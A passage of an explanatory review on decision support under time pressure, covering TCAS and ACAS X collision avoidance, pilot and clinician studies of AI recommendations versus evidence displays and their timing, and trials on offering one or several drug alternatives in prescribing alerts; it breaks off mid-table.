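| 13 | The Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller did not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster, and the copilot repeated this aloud. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. |

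TCAS had correctly estimated the time to collision. When it gave its first instructions, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 miles a second, so they were about 35 seconds from colliding. It told the Boeing crew to descend because their aircraft was about 50 feet lower.

The controller and TCAS had each committed to one action, but the two actions were incompatible, so the Tupolev crew had to choose between them. The controller's instruction came seven seconds before TCAS's. BFU found that the controller's instruction settled the crew's uncertainty about the traffic on their display, and assumed that they would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first. The investigators could not establish why the pilot in command continued the descent. He may have trusted controllers more, doubted TCAS, or not known that it normally gives the other crew the opposite instruction.

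The Tupolev crew's manual gave conflicting guidance. It described following controllers and keeping a visual lookout as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The Tupolev pilots had trained on TCAS only in a classroom, whereas the Boeing pilots had also practised on a simulator.

The Boeing crew followed TCAS's instruction to descend, which kept them level with the Tupolev. The instruction was sound only if the other crew followed theirs. TCAS could reverse its instructions, but only if the aircraft had swapped vertical positions and were more than 100 feet apart. These two were descending together, less than 100 feet apart. Designers had set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less.

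### Obeying TCAS over a controller

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended an international rule requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. This advice already appeared in some guidance, including a 1998 leaflet from European aviation authorities, but the guidance did not bind either airline. International documents described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their own judgement.

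ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, later adopted wording that removes most of this freedom. The European version, which Britain retains in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports the instruction, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Under ICAO's wording, warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or approaching ground still take priority.

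The aviation journalist David Learmount describes a similar conflict in which the aircraft missed each other. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 767 to climb immediately, just before its collision-avoidance system told them to descend. The crew of an Airbus A319 were following their own instruction to climb. The two aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

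Pilots may also override the system because they think they can see the other aircraft. EASA (2013), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned that some crews thought their manuals allowed this. ICAO cautions that the aircraft they see may not be the one that caused the alert, and that judging its path by eye is especially unreliable at night.

Strict obedience makes sense only if the instruction is usually better than the pilot's own choice. The BFU argued that it is, because pilots have no better basis for deciding in the time available. The system also has to keep unnecessary alarms rare. Prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but EUROCONTROL says they would have produced so many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace that crews would have stopped believing them.

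### Instructions derived from costs

Engineers wrote TCAS as a set of rules and thresholds. For its successor, ACAS X, they specified how bad each outcome is and let a computer work out the best instruction for each situation. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* introduced standards for two versions from November 2022, ACAS Xa for large commercial aircraft and ACAS Xo for special situations such as landings on parallel runways. Both received approval for use in European airspace in March 2025.

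The engineers assign a very large penalty to a near-collision and much smaller ones to alerts and reversals. They also model how aircraft move and how pilots respond to instructions. A computer then uses a method called *dynamic programming*, working backwards from the moment of closest approach to calculate the expected penalty for each possible instruction at each earlier moment. It stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates where both aircraft are and how they are moving, allows for uncertainty in its measurements, and uses the table to find the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

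In this invented example, a near-collision costs 10,000 points, a first alert 20 and a reversal 40.

| Situation | Possible action | Chance of near-collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away | No alert | 0.1% | 10 |
| | "Descend" | 0.01% | 1 + 20 = 21 |
| Other aircraft closer | No alert | 2% | 200 |
| | "Descend" | 0.1% | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| | "Climb" | 0.4% | 40 + 20 = 60 |
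| Other aircraft also descends | Keep descending | 5% | 500 |
| | Reverse to "climb" | 1% | 100 + 40 = 140 |

The system stays silent at first, then tells the pilot to descend, and finally reverses that instruction. If continuing to descend had carried a risk of only 1.2%, its penalty of 120 would have been lower than the penalty for reversing, and the system would have kept the instruction. The real calculation also includes the expected penalties for later alerts and reversals, so waiting is often best while the other aircraft may still turn away.

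With these values, an alert is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a near-collision by more than 0.2 percentage points (20/10,000). The action threshold in medicine uses the same reasoning.

The penalties make the designers' priorities explicit. Raising the penalty for an alert reduces unnecessary alarms but increases the risk of collision, and raising the penalty for a reversal makes instructions steadier but slower to correct. The calculation also depends on a model of pilots' behaviour, so the probabilities in the table will be wrong if pilots disobey more often than modelled.

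### Stating the problem or commanding an action

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane stall, meaning it abruptly loses lift. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot whose wing has stalled should lower the nose and add power, while one whose tailplane has stalled should pull the nose up and retract the flaps. A pilot who confuses the two can make the stall worse.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two kinds of help with this decision. They divided 27 pilots into three equal groups, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches involving ice. One group had no aid, the second had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, and the third had a *command display* that showed the pilot what to do. They varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar,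 when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on. They measured how well the pilots handled each encounter.

Accurate information helped pilots with either display. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots with no aid. Wrong information hurt performance most when it came as a command and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should generally prefer status displays in high-risk work unless they can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

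The more a command display helps when it is right, the less reliable it needs to be. Let *G* be its extra benefit over a status display when the information is accurate, and *L* its extra harm when the information is wrong. A command display is better if its reliability is above *L*/(*L* + *G*). If *L* is four times *G*, the threshold is 80%. If pilots can work out the right action in time once they know the problem, *G* is close to zero and the threshold approaches 100%, which is in effect the threshold Sarter and Schroeder recommended. A novice who would not know what to do about tailplane ice would gain much more from a command.

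The experiment had only nine pilots in each group, and it did not test option lists. A status display gives one diagnosis and leaves the action to the pilot. This probably helps when the diagnosis is wrong, because the pilot has one more chance to notice that it does not match the aircraft's behavior.

That extra step can also go wrong. A TCAS traffic advisory resembles a status display because it points out another aircraft without telling the pilot to manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes pilots who received one, or saw an aircraft on their display, and then ignored their controller's instructions and manoeuvred unnecessarily. The controller often had a plan for the next several minutes that the pilots could not see on their screens.

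### Seeing a poor plan early

Pilots planning a route have more time to check a computer's advice, but it can still mislead them. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment in which 30 airline pilots each used one of three versions of a planning tool to change their routes to avoid bad weather. In the first, pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences, such as the fuel needed. The second could also search for a route that met limits the pilot had set. The third proposed a route automatically.

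In one scenario the computer's plan was poor, and pilots who saw it early were more likely to accept it than pilots who had to develop their own. The pilots thought aloud as they worked so the researchers could follow their reasoning. Seeing the plan early affected how they assessed the weather and the alternatives, so the problem was not only that pilots accepted a plan to save effort. The plan had already influenced their judgement by the time they checked it.

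Three decades later, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested whether a different kind of support would avoid this. They asked 32 professional pilots to decide where to land when they could not continue to their destination. Each pilot flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and their weather, runways and distance. There were four versions of the tablet, with eight pilots using each:

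- The basic version showed the table of airports without any AI support.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports during an emergency and marked up to three as recommended.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, during normal flight as well as in an emergency. It did not recommend any airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

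The recommendation version therefore gave a short ranked list, not a single recommendation. The researchers had tuned the ranking formula by hand.

The most revealing scenario had no time pressure. Hamburg airport had closed, and the system's top recommendation was Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and seemed sensible. But the system did not account for traffic, and other flights diverted from Hamburg would be heading to Hanover too. The researchers told pilots who asked about traffic that Hanover was running out of space. They counted pilots as over-relying on the system if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

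One of the eight pilots with the basic version did this, compared with six with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with the combined version. Only the increase from one to six was statistically significant. With groups this small, the difference between six and four could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that continuous support was safer than recommendations. Three pilots in the recommendation group had set the recommendations aside to think for themselves. Two of these three avoided Hanover because of traffic, and no one else in the group did.

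The highlights could mislead pilots too. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and some pilots found this hard to ignore even though they knew the runway was safe. One said the red had made him look more closely at Hanover. Pilots can therefore read a colour as a recommendation even when the designer did not intend one.

### When recommendations save time

Recommendations did not consistently speed up decisions. After an engine failure, which was moderately urgent, pilots with recommendations decided an average of 85 seconds sooner than those with the basic version, pilots with continuous support 99 seconds sooner, and pilots with both 119 seconds sooner. The 85-second difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another. When Hamburg closed, none of the versions saved a significant amount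 of time.

The most urgent scenario was a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this difference was also not statistically significant at the 5% level. Many of them had already chosen Casablanca for an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who had not planned ahead had to check the recommendation first.

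In this scenario, pilots tended to look only at the first airport on the screen. All but one of the 32 chose Casablanca, including nearly everyone without AI support. Fourteen said they would normally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Under time pressure, many pilots treated a ranked list as a single recommendation, so the quality of the top item matters much more than that of the rest.

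The pilots disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or suggested adding them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the tool's main value was that it gathered scattered information in one place. Some suggested that it should show its recommendation only after the pilot had decided. One compared this to good crew practice, where a captain who names an airport first is likely to hear agreement instead of an independent opinion.

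### Reliability and spare time

The Hanover results allow a rough estimate of how reliable recommendations must be to improve pilots' choices. Seven of the eight pilots with the basic version avoided the poor choice, compared with two of the eight with recommendations. Suppose that pilots choose well 87.5% of the time without a recommendation, recover from a bad recommendation 25% of the time, and always accept a good one. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is good, pilots who receive one choose well with probability *p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). This exceeds 87.5% only if *p* is above 83%.

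That threshold is lower when pilots have less time. If deciding without a recommendation took longer and the delay reduced the value of a good choice by a tenth, a recommendation would be worthwhile when *p* was above 70%. These figures come from one scenario and 16 pilots, so they illustrate the trade-off and should not be used as design targets. They also assume that pilots without AI support would do equally well in other situations, but pilots might depend much more on advice in an unfamiliar emergency.

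A tool that is nearly always right gives its users little practice at rejecting its advice, so they may miss the remaining errors. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) reports experiments on simple tasks in which members of the public were especially likely to over-rely on AI when decisions were difficult and after repeated use.

To correct the system, pilots also need information it lacks. In the Hanover scenario, they could consider the other diverted flights. In a TCAS encounter, the computers have exchanged their choices, but the pilots may not know what each other will do. Checking the instruction would also use up the seconds needed to carry it out.

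TCAS changes the form of its advice as time runs out. It points out the traffic at 48 seconds and gives an instruction at 35. A diversion tool could do something similar over a longer period. It could highlight problems at nearby airports while the flight is normal, recommend an airport after the pilot has formed a plan, and recommend one immediately only when an emergency leaves no time for that.

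## A trauma display with and without recommendations

Hospital trauma teams also decide under time pressure, but they get their information gradually. When an injured child arrives, the team hears the ambulance crew's report, measures vital signs and examines the child from head to toe, while deciding whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI display helps with these decisions, and whether it should recommend a treatment or only summarise the facts.

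They recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other qualified clinicians from six US health systems. Each judged 12 cases based on real patients at a children's hospital, most of them hard to call. A recorded voice described the case for about a minute and a half, and the clinician had until 30 seconds after it stopped to choose treatments. The researchers excluded one person who had technical problems, which left 34 people making two decisions in each of 12 cases, or 816 decisions. Each clinician worked with three kinds of support:

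- In three cases there was no AI support.
- In three cases a display summarised the findings as the voice reported them, and highlighted abnormal results and changes in vital signs.
- In six cases the same summary appeared, and when the voice stopped the display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for or against each treatment.

The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. Of the 12 recommendations prepared for each clinician, nine were right and three were wrong.

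### What the odds ratios show

The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 55% accuracy, the odds are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise the odds to 2.2, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 69%.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and recommendation against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
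| Summary alone against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

Only the first comparison is statistically significant. The experiment shows that a summary with a recommendation was better than no support, but it does not show that it was better than the summary alone. That depends on the direct comparison between the two displays, not on which of them significantly beat no support. The interval for the direct comparison runs from slightly worse odds to about twice the odds. The estimate for the summary alone is also less precise because the clinicians made only 204 decisions with it, half as many as with the recommendation.

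Clinicians were right about 55% of the time without support and about 65% with a recommendation. Someone who waited for every recommendation and followed it would have been right 75% of the time. The clinicians did worse than this partly because they often didn't wait for the recommendation. The physicians in the sepsis experiment, by contrast, did better than the advice they received.

### Advice that arrives after the decision

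In about half of the 816 decisions, clinicians chose a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs but before the examination findings. They changed their first answer in only 11% of decisions. So many had already made up their minds, or moved on to the next case, by the time the recommendation was due.

| What the clinician did | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
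| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Already had the right answer and kept it | 88 | 29 |
| Already had the wrong answer and kept it | 51 | 26 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15 | 1 |
| Gave a first answer afterwards, correctly | 29 | 6 |
| Ended with a wrong answer in another way, or ran out of time | 20 | 9 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

When a right recommendation contradicted a clinician's wrong answer, the clinician corrected the answer in only 15 of 66 decisions. These corrections made up about 4% of all decisions in these cases, less than half of the raw improvement over no support. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations.

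Some of the improvement was present before any recommendation appeared. Among final answers chosen while the voice was still speaking, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with the summary alone, although the displays were identical up to that point. A small part of this gap arises because early mistakes that people later corrected don't count as early answers. Chance or differences between the cases may explain the rest. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reading the recommendations caused the improvement.

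The obvious remedy is to recommend earlier, while more clinicians are undecided, but the advice then rests on less information. Earlier advice can still help more, even if it is less accurate. In an invented example, clinicians deciding alone are right 55% of the time and follow the advice only if they are still undecided. The gain in accuracy is the share of clinicians who are undecided multiplied by the advisor's advantage in accuracy over them. If 60% are undecided after the vital signs and the advisor is right 65% of the time, accuracy rises by 6 percentage points (0.60 × 0.10). If the advisor waits for the examination and is right 75% of the time, but only 20% are still undecided, accuracy rises by 4 points (0.20 × 0.20).

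Mastrianni and colleagues add that early advice can stop a team from preparing a treatment the child does not need. They also suggest that a system could help people decide whether to wait by estimating how likely a missing result is to change the recommendation, how long the result will take and how the patient's condition may change meanwhile. A surgeon could use those estimates to decide whether to operate before a brain scan.

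### Wrong recommendations and divided clinicians

The wrong recommendations rarely changed a right answer. Clinicians already had the right answer in 31 decisions when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they switched to the wrong answer in two of them. Clinicians who had not yet answered were more susceptible, and six of their 12 first answers after a wrong recommendation agreed with it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that showing advice earlier would cause more over-reliance than this experiment found, because more people would see it before forming a view.

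Participants were sharply divided over the recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, often to check a decision they had already made. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation because "it forces me to stop and think." Twelve ignored them, and several of those twelve thought the recommendations lacked nuance. One senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" when the AI disagreed, and a surgical trainee expected to be afraid of contradicting it during a real emergency. Others worried that overruling the AI could cause distrust within the team or legal trouble.

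Clinicians had fewer concerns about the summary, which one called "pretty objective". But a summary can mislead by emphasising the wrong finding, and this one did not show which examinations the team had yet to do. People may also check a summary less carefully because it doesn't look like advice, and they still have to decide what to do. In interviews before the experiment, one physician asked about a display that gave only a risk level, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

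### The case for evidence without a recommendation

The designers of the trauma display drew on the computer scientist Tim Miller's argument that decision aids should often not recommend anything. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an opinion and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and only three chose Bluster.

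Miller calls the Prudence approach *evaluative AI*. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool then lists evidence for it, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and against it, such as itching and an asymmetric shape. The doctor can do the same for the other diagnoses before deciding.

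Miller makes two main arguments for this approach. First, a recommendation fixes attention on a single answer, which people then accept without enough thought or reject because they distrust the machine. An explanation that only defends the recommendation doesn't help them judge the alternatives. Second, good decision makers start with a hunch and test it. In a study Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every possibility open did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

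This resembles the recognition-primed decisions of Klein's fire commanders. But the commanders usually decided in under a minute, and Miller limits evaluative AI to infrequent decisions with substantial stakes and enough time to explore the options. He also concedes that it is unlikely to reduce mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. His argument therefore does not count against giving a single instruction in an emergency. The trauma summary did not fully test his argument, because clinicians could not choose a hypothesis and see the evidence for and against it.

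### Tests of evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled comparison in *Towards the New XAI*. They measured evidence using the *weight of evidence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how common a finding is if a hypothesis is true and how common it is if the hypothesis is false. If 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only 10% of other lesions do, the ratio is 4 and the weight is +2 in base 2. If 10% of the carcinomas itch and 20% of other lesions do, the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is −1. A lesion that bleeds and itches has a total weight of +1, which doubles the odds of carcinoma if the two findings are independent.

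The experiment used house prices so that members of the public could take part. The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the answer it supported. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without the model's answer.

| | Answer and evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
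|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The *Brier score* penalises people for being confident when wrong or unsure when right. The group that saw evidence for all three prices had the best score and took no longer than the others. This group followed the model's mistakes much less often than the group that saw a recommendation, but it also missed more of the model's right answers.

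The balance between these effects depends on how often the model is right, and Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. Seeing a recommendation instead of the full evidence raised agreement with right answers by 6.6 percentage points and agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 points. If everyone who rejected a wrong answer found the right one, the recommendation would produce more correct decisions once the model was right more than 76% of the time (20.6/27.2). If only half did, the threshold would be 61%. These estimates assume people would treat a better model the same way, although they would probably trust it more.

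Evidence can also mislead without a recommendation. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, but the true price was high. In a follow-up in which 95 people explained their choices, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

In a later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme linked some of them. The AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while people who saw only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

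The kinds of mistake did differ. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before answering yes, which tends to produce more false alarms and fewer missed themes. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this shift. Benk and Miller regard it as a hidden bias and prefer designs that don't change how much evidence people require. But people without AI were very reluctant to answer yes, so the shift was away from an extreme. By the reasoning behind the action threshold, needing less evidence may be an improvement where missing a case is much worse than a false alarm.

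Information helps most when it supplies a fact the person lacks. In *Effect of clinical decision support systems on emergency medicine physicians' decision-making* (2022), Assadi, Laussen and colleagues gave seven emergency physicians a display about children born with heart defects. One physician treated a simulated child whose blood oxygen saturation was 64%, which would be alarming in most children. The display gave this child's normal range as 70% to 80%, so the reading was less alarming than it looked. With the display, physicians voiced more than twice as many decisions specific to the heart condition. The pilot study did not measure whether those decisions were better.

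### Before or after a first judgement

A designer who wants to recommend something must still choose whether to give the advice at the start or ask the person to decide first. Asking first is a common way to reduce over-reliance, because it makes people think before they see the AI's answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking first still works when people are in a hurry.

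In their second experiment, 316 members of the public prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. They had 20 minutes to treat as many as they could. Half worked under time pressure, with one clock for the whole session and another showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per patient. The best medicine earned a full point, and a merely adequate one earned half a point. The AI scored 70% on this scale. Over-reliance was the share of the AI's wrong or merely adequate answers that people accepted.

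| | Score | Seconds per patient | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No pressure, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No pressure, advice second | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Pressure, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Pressure, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Pressure, advice second | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, the order made no significant difference. Under pressure, people who saw the advice first took 14 seconds less per patient and accepted more of the AI's mistakes, but their scores were not significantly lower. They earned about 1.08 points a minute, compared with 0.83 for people who saw the advice second. On these figures, giving the advice first would be better for a doctor with a queue of patients. For a single patient, a 14-second delay would reduce the value of a right decision by 1.4% if each minute reduced it by 6%. That would offset most of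 the two-point difference in scores, even if the difference were real.

The best order also depended on the person. Some participants consistently over-relied on the AI, and their behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second. In a group that saw mixed formats under time pressure, these participants scored about 55% on hard puzzles when advice came first and 70% when it came second. Participants who over-relied less did about equally well either way and were usually faster with the advice first. A system could learn whether a user tends to over-rely on it, but probably not during a new user's first emergency.

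Time pressure seems to strengthen the influence of whatever comes first. Two earlier studies reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry stay closer to an AI prediction if they see it at the start, and closer to their own answer if they see it later. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimate first, then moved it about halfway towards the AI's on average. Logic puzzles also differ from trauma care because all the information in a puzzle is available at the start, so early advice is no less accurate than late advice.

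Low stakes are another limitation. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked people to identify fake hotel reviews and gave them AI advice after their first judgement. People who stood to lose more of a bonus were more likely than people on fixed pay to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but their overall accuracy was no better.

### Experiments with clinicians

Physicians may use advice differently because they can judge it against their own training. In the sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues expected less prescriptive advice to leave physicians more room to reason, but found no sign that it did. Physicians who saw treatments to avoid made the best choice in 42.9% of decisions, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation (56.3%). Of the seven physicians who wrote that the AI had made them think harder, five were in the single-recommendation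 group. The researchers suggest that a simple recommendation leaves physicians more attention for the patient. They propose showing the most direct advice first and letting physicians open the alternatives.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) varied when 70 US physicians received AI advice while diagnosing difficult written cases. The AI gave a ranked list of five diagnoses and seven next steps. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering alone, and 85% when they consulted it first. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

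Asking the physician first also seemed to weaken the second opinion. The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but judging from the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced it. A designer could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it sees the physician's answers. Each case took more than ten minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions that take seconds.

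Advice given after a physician has made a plan can still change it substantially when the physician knows less about the problem. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote a plan and then reviewed the AI's recommendations. Their agreement with clinical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. In specialist cases it doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%, and physicians left 7.5% of their plans unchanged, compared with 22.1% in familiar cases. The trauma clinicians were less willing to change their answers, but they were working in their own field and under time pressure.

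Making a plan first can also help physicians recognise dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians treated simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians chose drug doses, saw the AI's doses and then said whether they would stop the AI from giving its doses automatically. They would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% including those where they asked a senior colleague for help. The unsafe doses were extreme, so subtler errors would probably be harder to catch.

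The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At these rates, if 950 of every 1,000 recommendations were safe, physicians would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and 276 of the safe ones. Rejecting a safe dose does no harm if the physician's own dose is just as good, but in an emergency each disagreement could delay treatment. The physicians in this study had no time limit.

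## One or several alternatives in alerts to family doctors

Medical record software can interrupt a doctor who is about to prescribe a drug and suggest an alternative. The alert's designer has to decide whether to name one alternative or several. An influential 1995 survey supported naming one, because a second alternative seemed to make doctors less likely to change anything, but a randomised trial thirty years later found the opposite.

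### The 1995 survey

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed a written case to family doctors in Ontario, and 287 of them replied. The patient had osteoarthritis and long-standing hip pain, and every option included a referral to a surgeon. Half the doctors, chosen at random, decided whether to also start one new drug. The other half could start either of two similar drugs, or neither. 72% of doctors chose to start a drug when there was one available, but only 53% did when there were two.

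The share of doctors who started no drug rose from 28% to 47% when a second drug was offered. This breaks a principle of choice theory called *regularity*, which holds that adding an option cannot make an existing option more popular. A doctor who thinks drug A is better than no drug has no obvious reason to refuse it once drug B is also available. If the two halves of the sample were alike, at least 19 doctors in every 100 would have started a drug when offered one and refused both when offered two.

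Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some doctors started neither of two similar drugs to avoid the difficulty of choosing between them. This is a form of *status-quo bias*, the tendency to keep a plan because it is already in place. *Decision Science Can Inform Clinical Trade-Offs Regarding Cardiotoxic Cancer Treatments* gives two reasons for this bias. People assume that the default is the preferred course, and departing from it takes effort and makes them feel more responsible for the result.

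The survey found similar shifts among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons, who set priorities for artery surgery, and 41 Ontario legislators, who considered closing a hospital. Legislators given a second hospital to consider were more likely to close neither, but only 32% of those contacted had replied. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* quotes the researchers cautioning that such effects are "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions." The researchers expected the effects mainly where the options conflict, the uncertainty is substantial or the consequences are long-term.

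Later writers did not always repeat that caution. The article on cancer treatments states as a general fact that default bias grows as doctors get more alternatives. Collins (2025) reports in *More options, more action* that other works had cited the survey 622 times by November 2025.

An early attempt to repeat the result had failed. In a doctoral dissertation, *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave the osteoarthritis case to 190 physicians and found no difference between those offered one drug and those offered two equally attractive ones. Whether physicians supervised medical students, and for how many hours, did seem to matter. If the two groups were equal in size, the study had roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as the original one, so this single failure casts doubt on the finding but doesn't overturn it.

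### The 2025 trial

In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) tested the idea again with 402 US primary care physicians recruited through an online survey panel. Each physician read two cases, and in both the alternatives were NSAIDs, the class of anti-inflammatory painkillers that includes ibuprofen.

The first case updated the 1995 case. A patient with hip osteoarthritis had tried one NSAID without much benefit, and the plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon. Doctors could follow that plan alone or also start a new NSAID. One group of doctors had one new NSAID as an option, and the other had two.

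In the second case, a patient with chronic back pain asked for another three-day supply of oxycodone, an opioid. As the doctor began the order, an alert suggested replacing it with an NSAID. Doctors in the control group saw one NSAID, and those in the other group saw two, three or four.

| Share of decisions to leave the existing plan | One alternative | Two or more | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
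|---|---|---|---|
| Hip pain: add an NSAID to the referral | 57.5% | 67.8% | 1.56 (1.04 to 2.34) |
| Back pain: an NSAID instead of oxycodone | 30.5% | 56.4% | 2.95 (1.96 to 4.45) |
| Both cases | 44.0% | 62.1% | 1.90 (1.09 to 3.30) |

The odds ratio for both cases accounts for each doctor answering twice. In the back-pain case, 55.2% of doctors left the existing plan when they saw two alternatives, 58.8% when they saw three and 55.2% when they saw four. The gain therefore came with the second alternative, with no sign of a further gain or a decline when doctors saw more. But each group had only 67 or 68 doctors, so the true rates for any two groups could differ by as much as 17 percentage points in either direction.

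Altinger and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the 1995 one because doctors may now know more about treating hip osteoarthritis, and because the new cases specified each drug's dose and frequency. They also note that every option in the 1995 case included surgical referral, which could have confounded the result. This explains little about the reversal, because every option in their own hip case also included surgical referral, and they still found an increase.

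The trial has weaknesses too. Women made up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative but 41% of the others, a gap that random assignment would produce less than once in a thousand trials. Teaching had seemed to matter in Roswarski's study, and 36% of the doctors who saw one alternative taught medical students for at least 11 hours a week, compared with 25% of the others. The main analysis did not adjust for these differences. They probably don't account for the 26-point gap in the back-pain case, but they could account for some of the 10-point gap in the hip case.

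### Why a second drug might help

One possible explanation is careless answering, because a doctor who picks at random leaves the existing plan half the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two. Altinger and colleagues reply that they excluded people who answered too fast or failed attention checks, and that the rate of leaving the plan did not keep rising with longer lists. The back-pain case also counts against this explanation, because a second drug raised the rate by 25 points, and it would have risen by only 17 if every doctor had picked at random.

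Another possible explanation is that a longer list is more likely to include a drug the doctor likes. The researchers drew each doctor's alternatives at random from a larger set of suitable NSAIDs, so no single popular drug could have produced the result, but a doctor who distrusts one NSAID could still accept another. If each drug independently suited 30.5% of doctors, at least one of two drugs would suit 1 − 0.695², or 51.7%, which is close to the observed rate. However, the rate should then have kept rising as more drugs were added to the list.

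| Alternatives shown (back-pain case) | Left the existing plan | Expected if everyone picked at random | Expected if each drug independently suited 30.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 50.0% | 30.5% |
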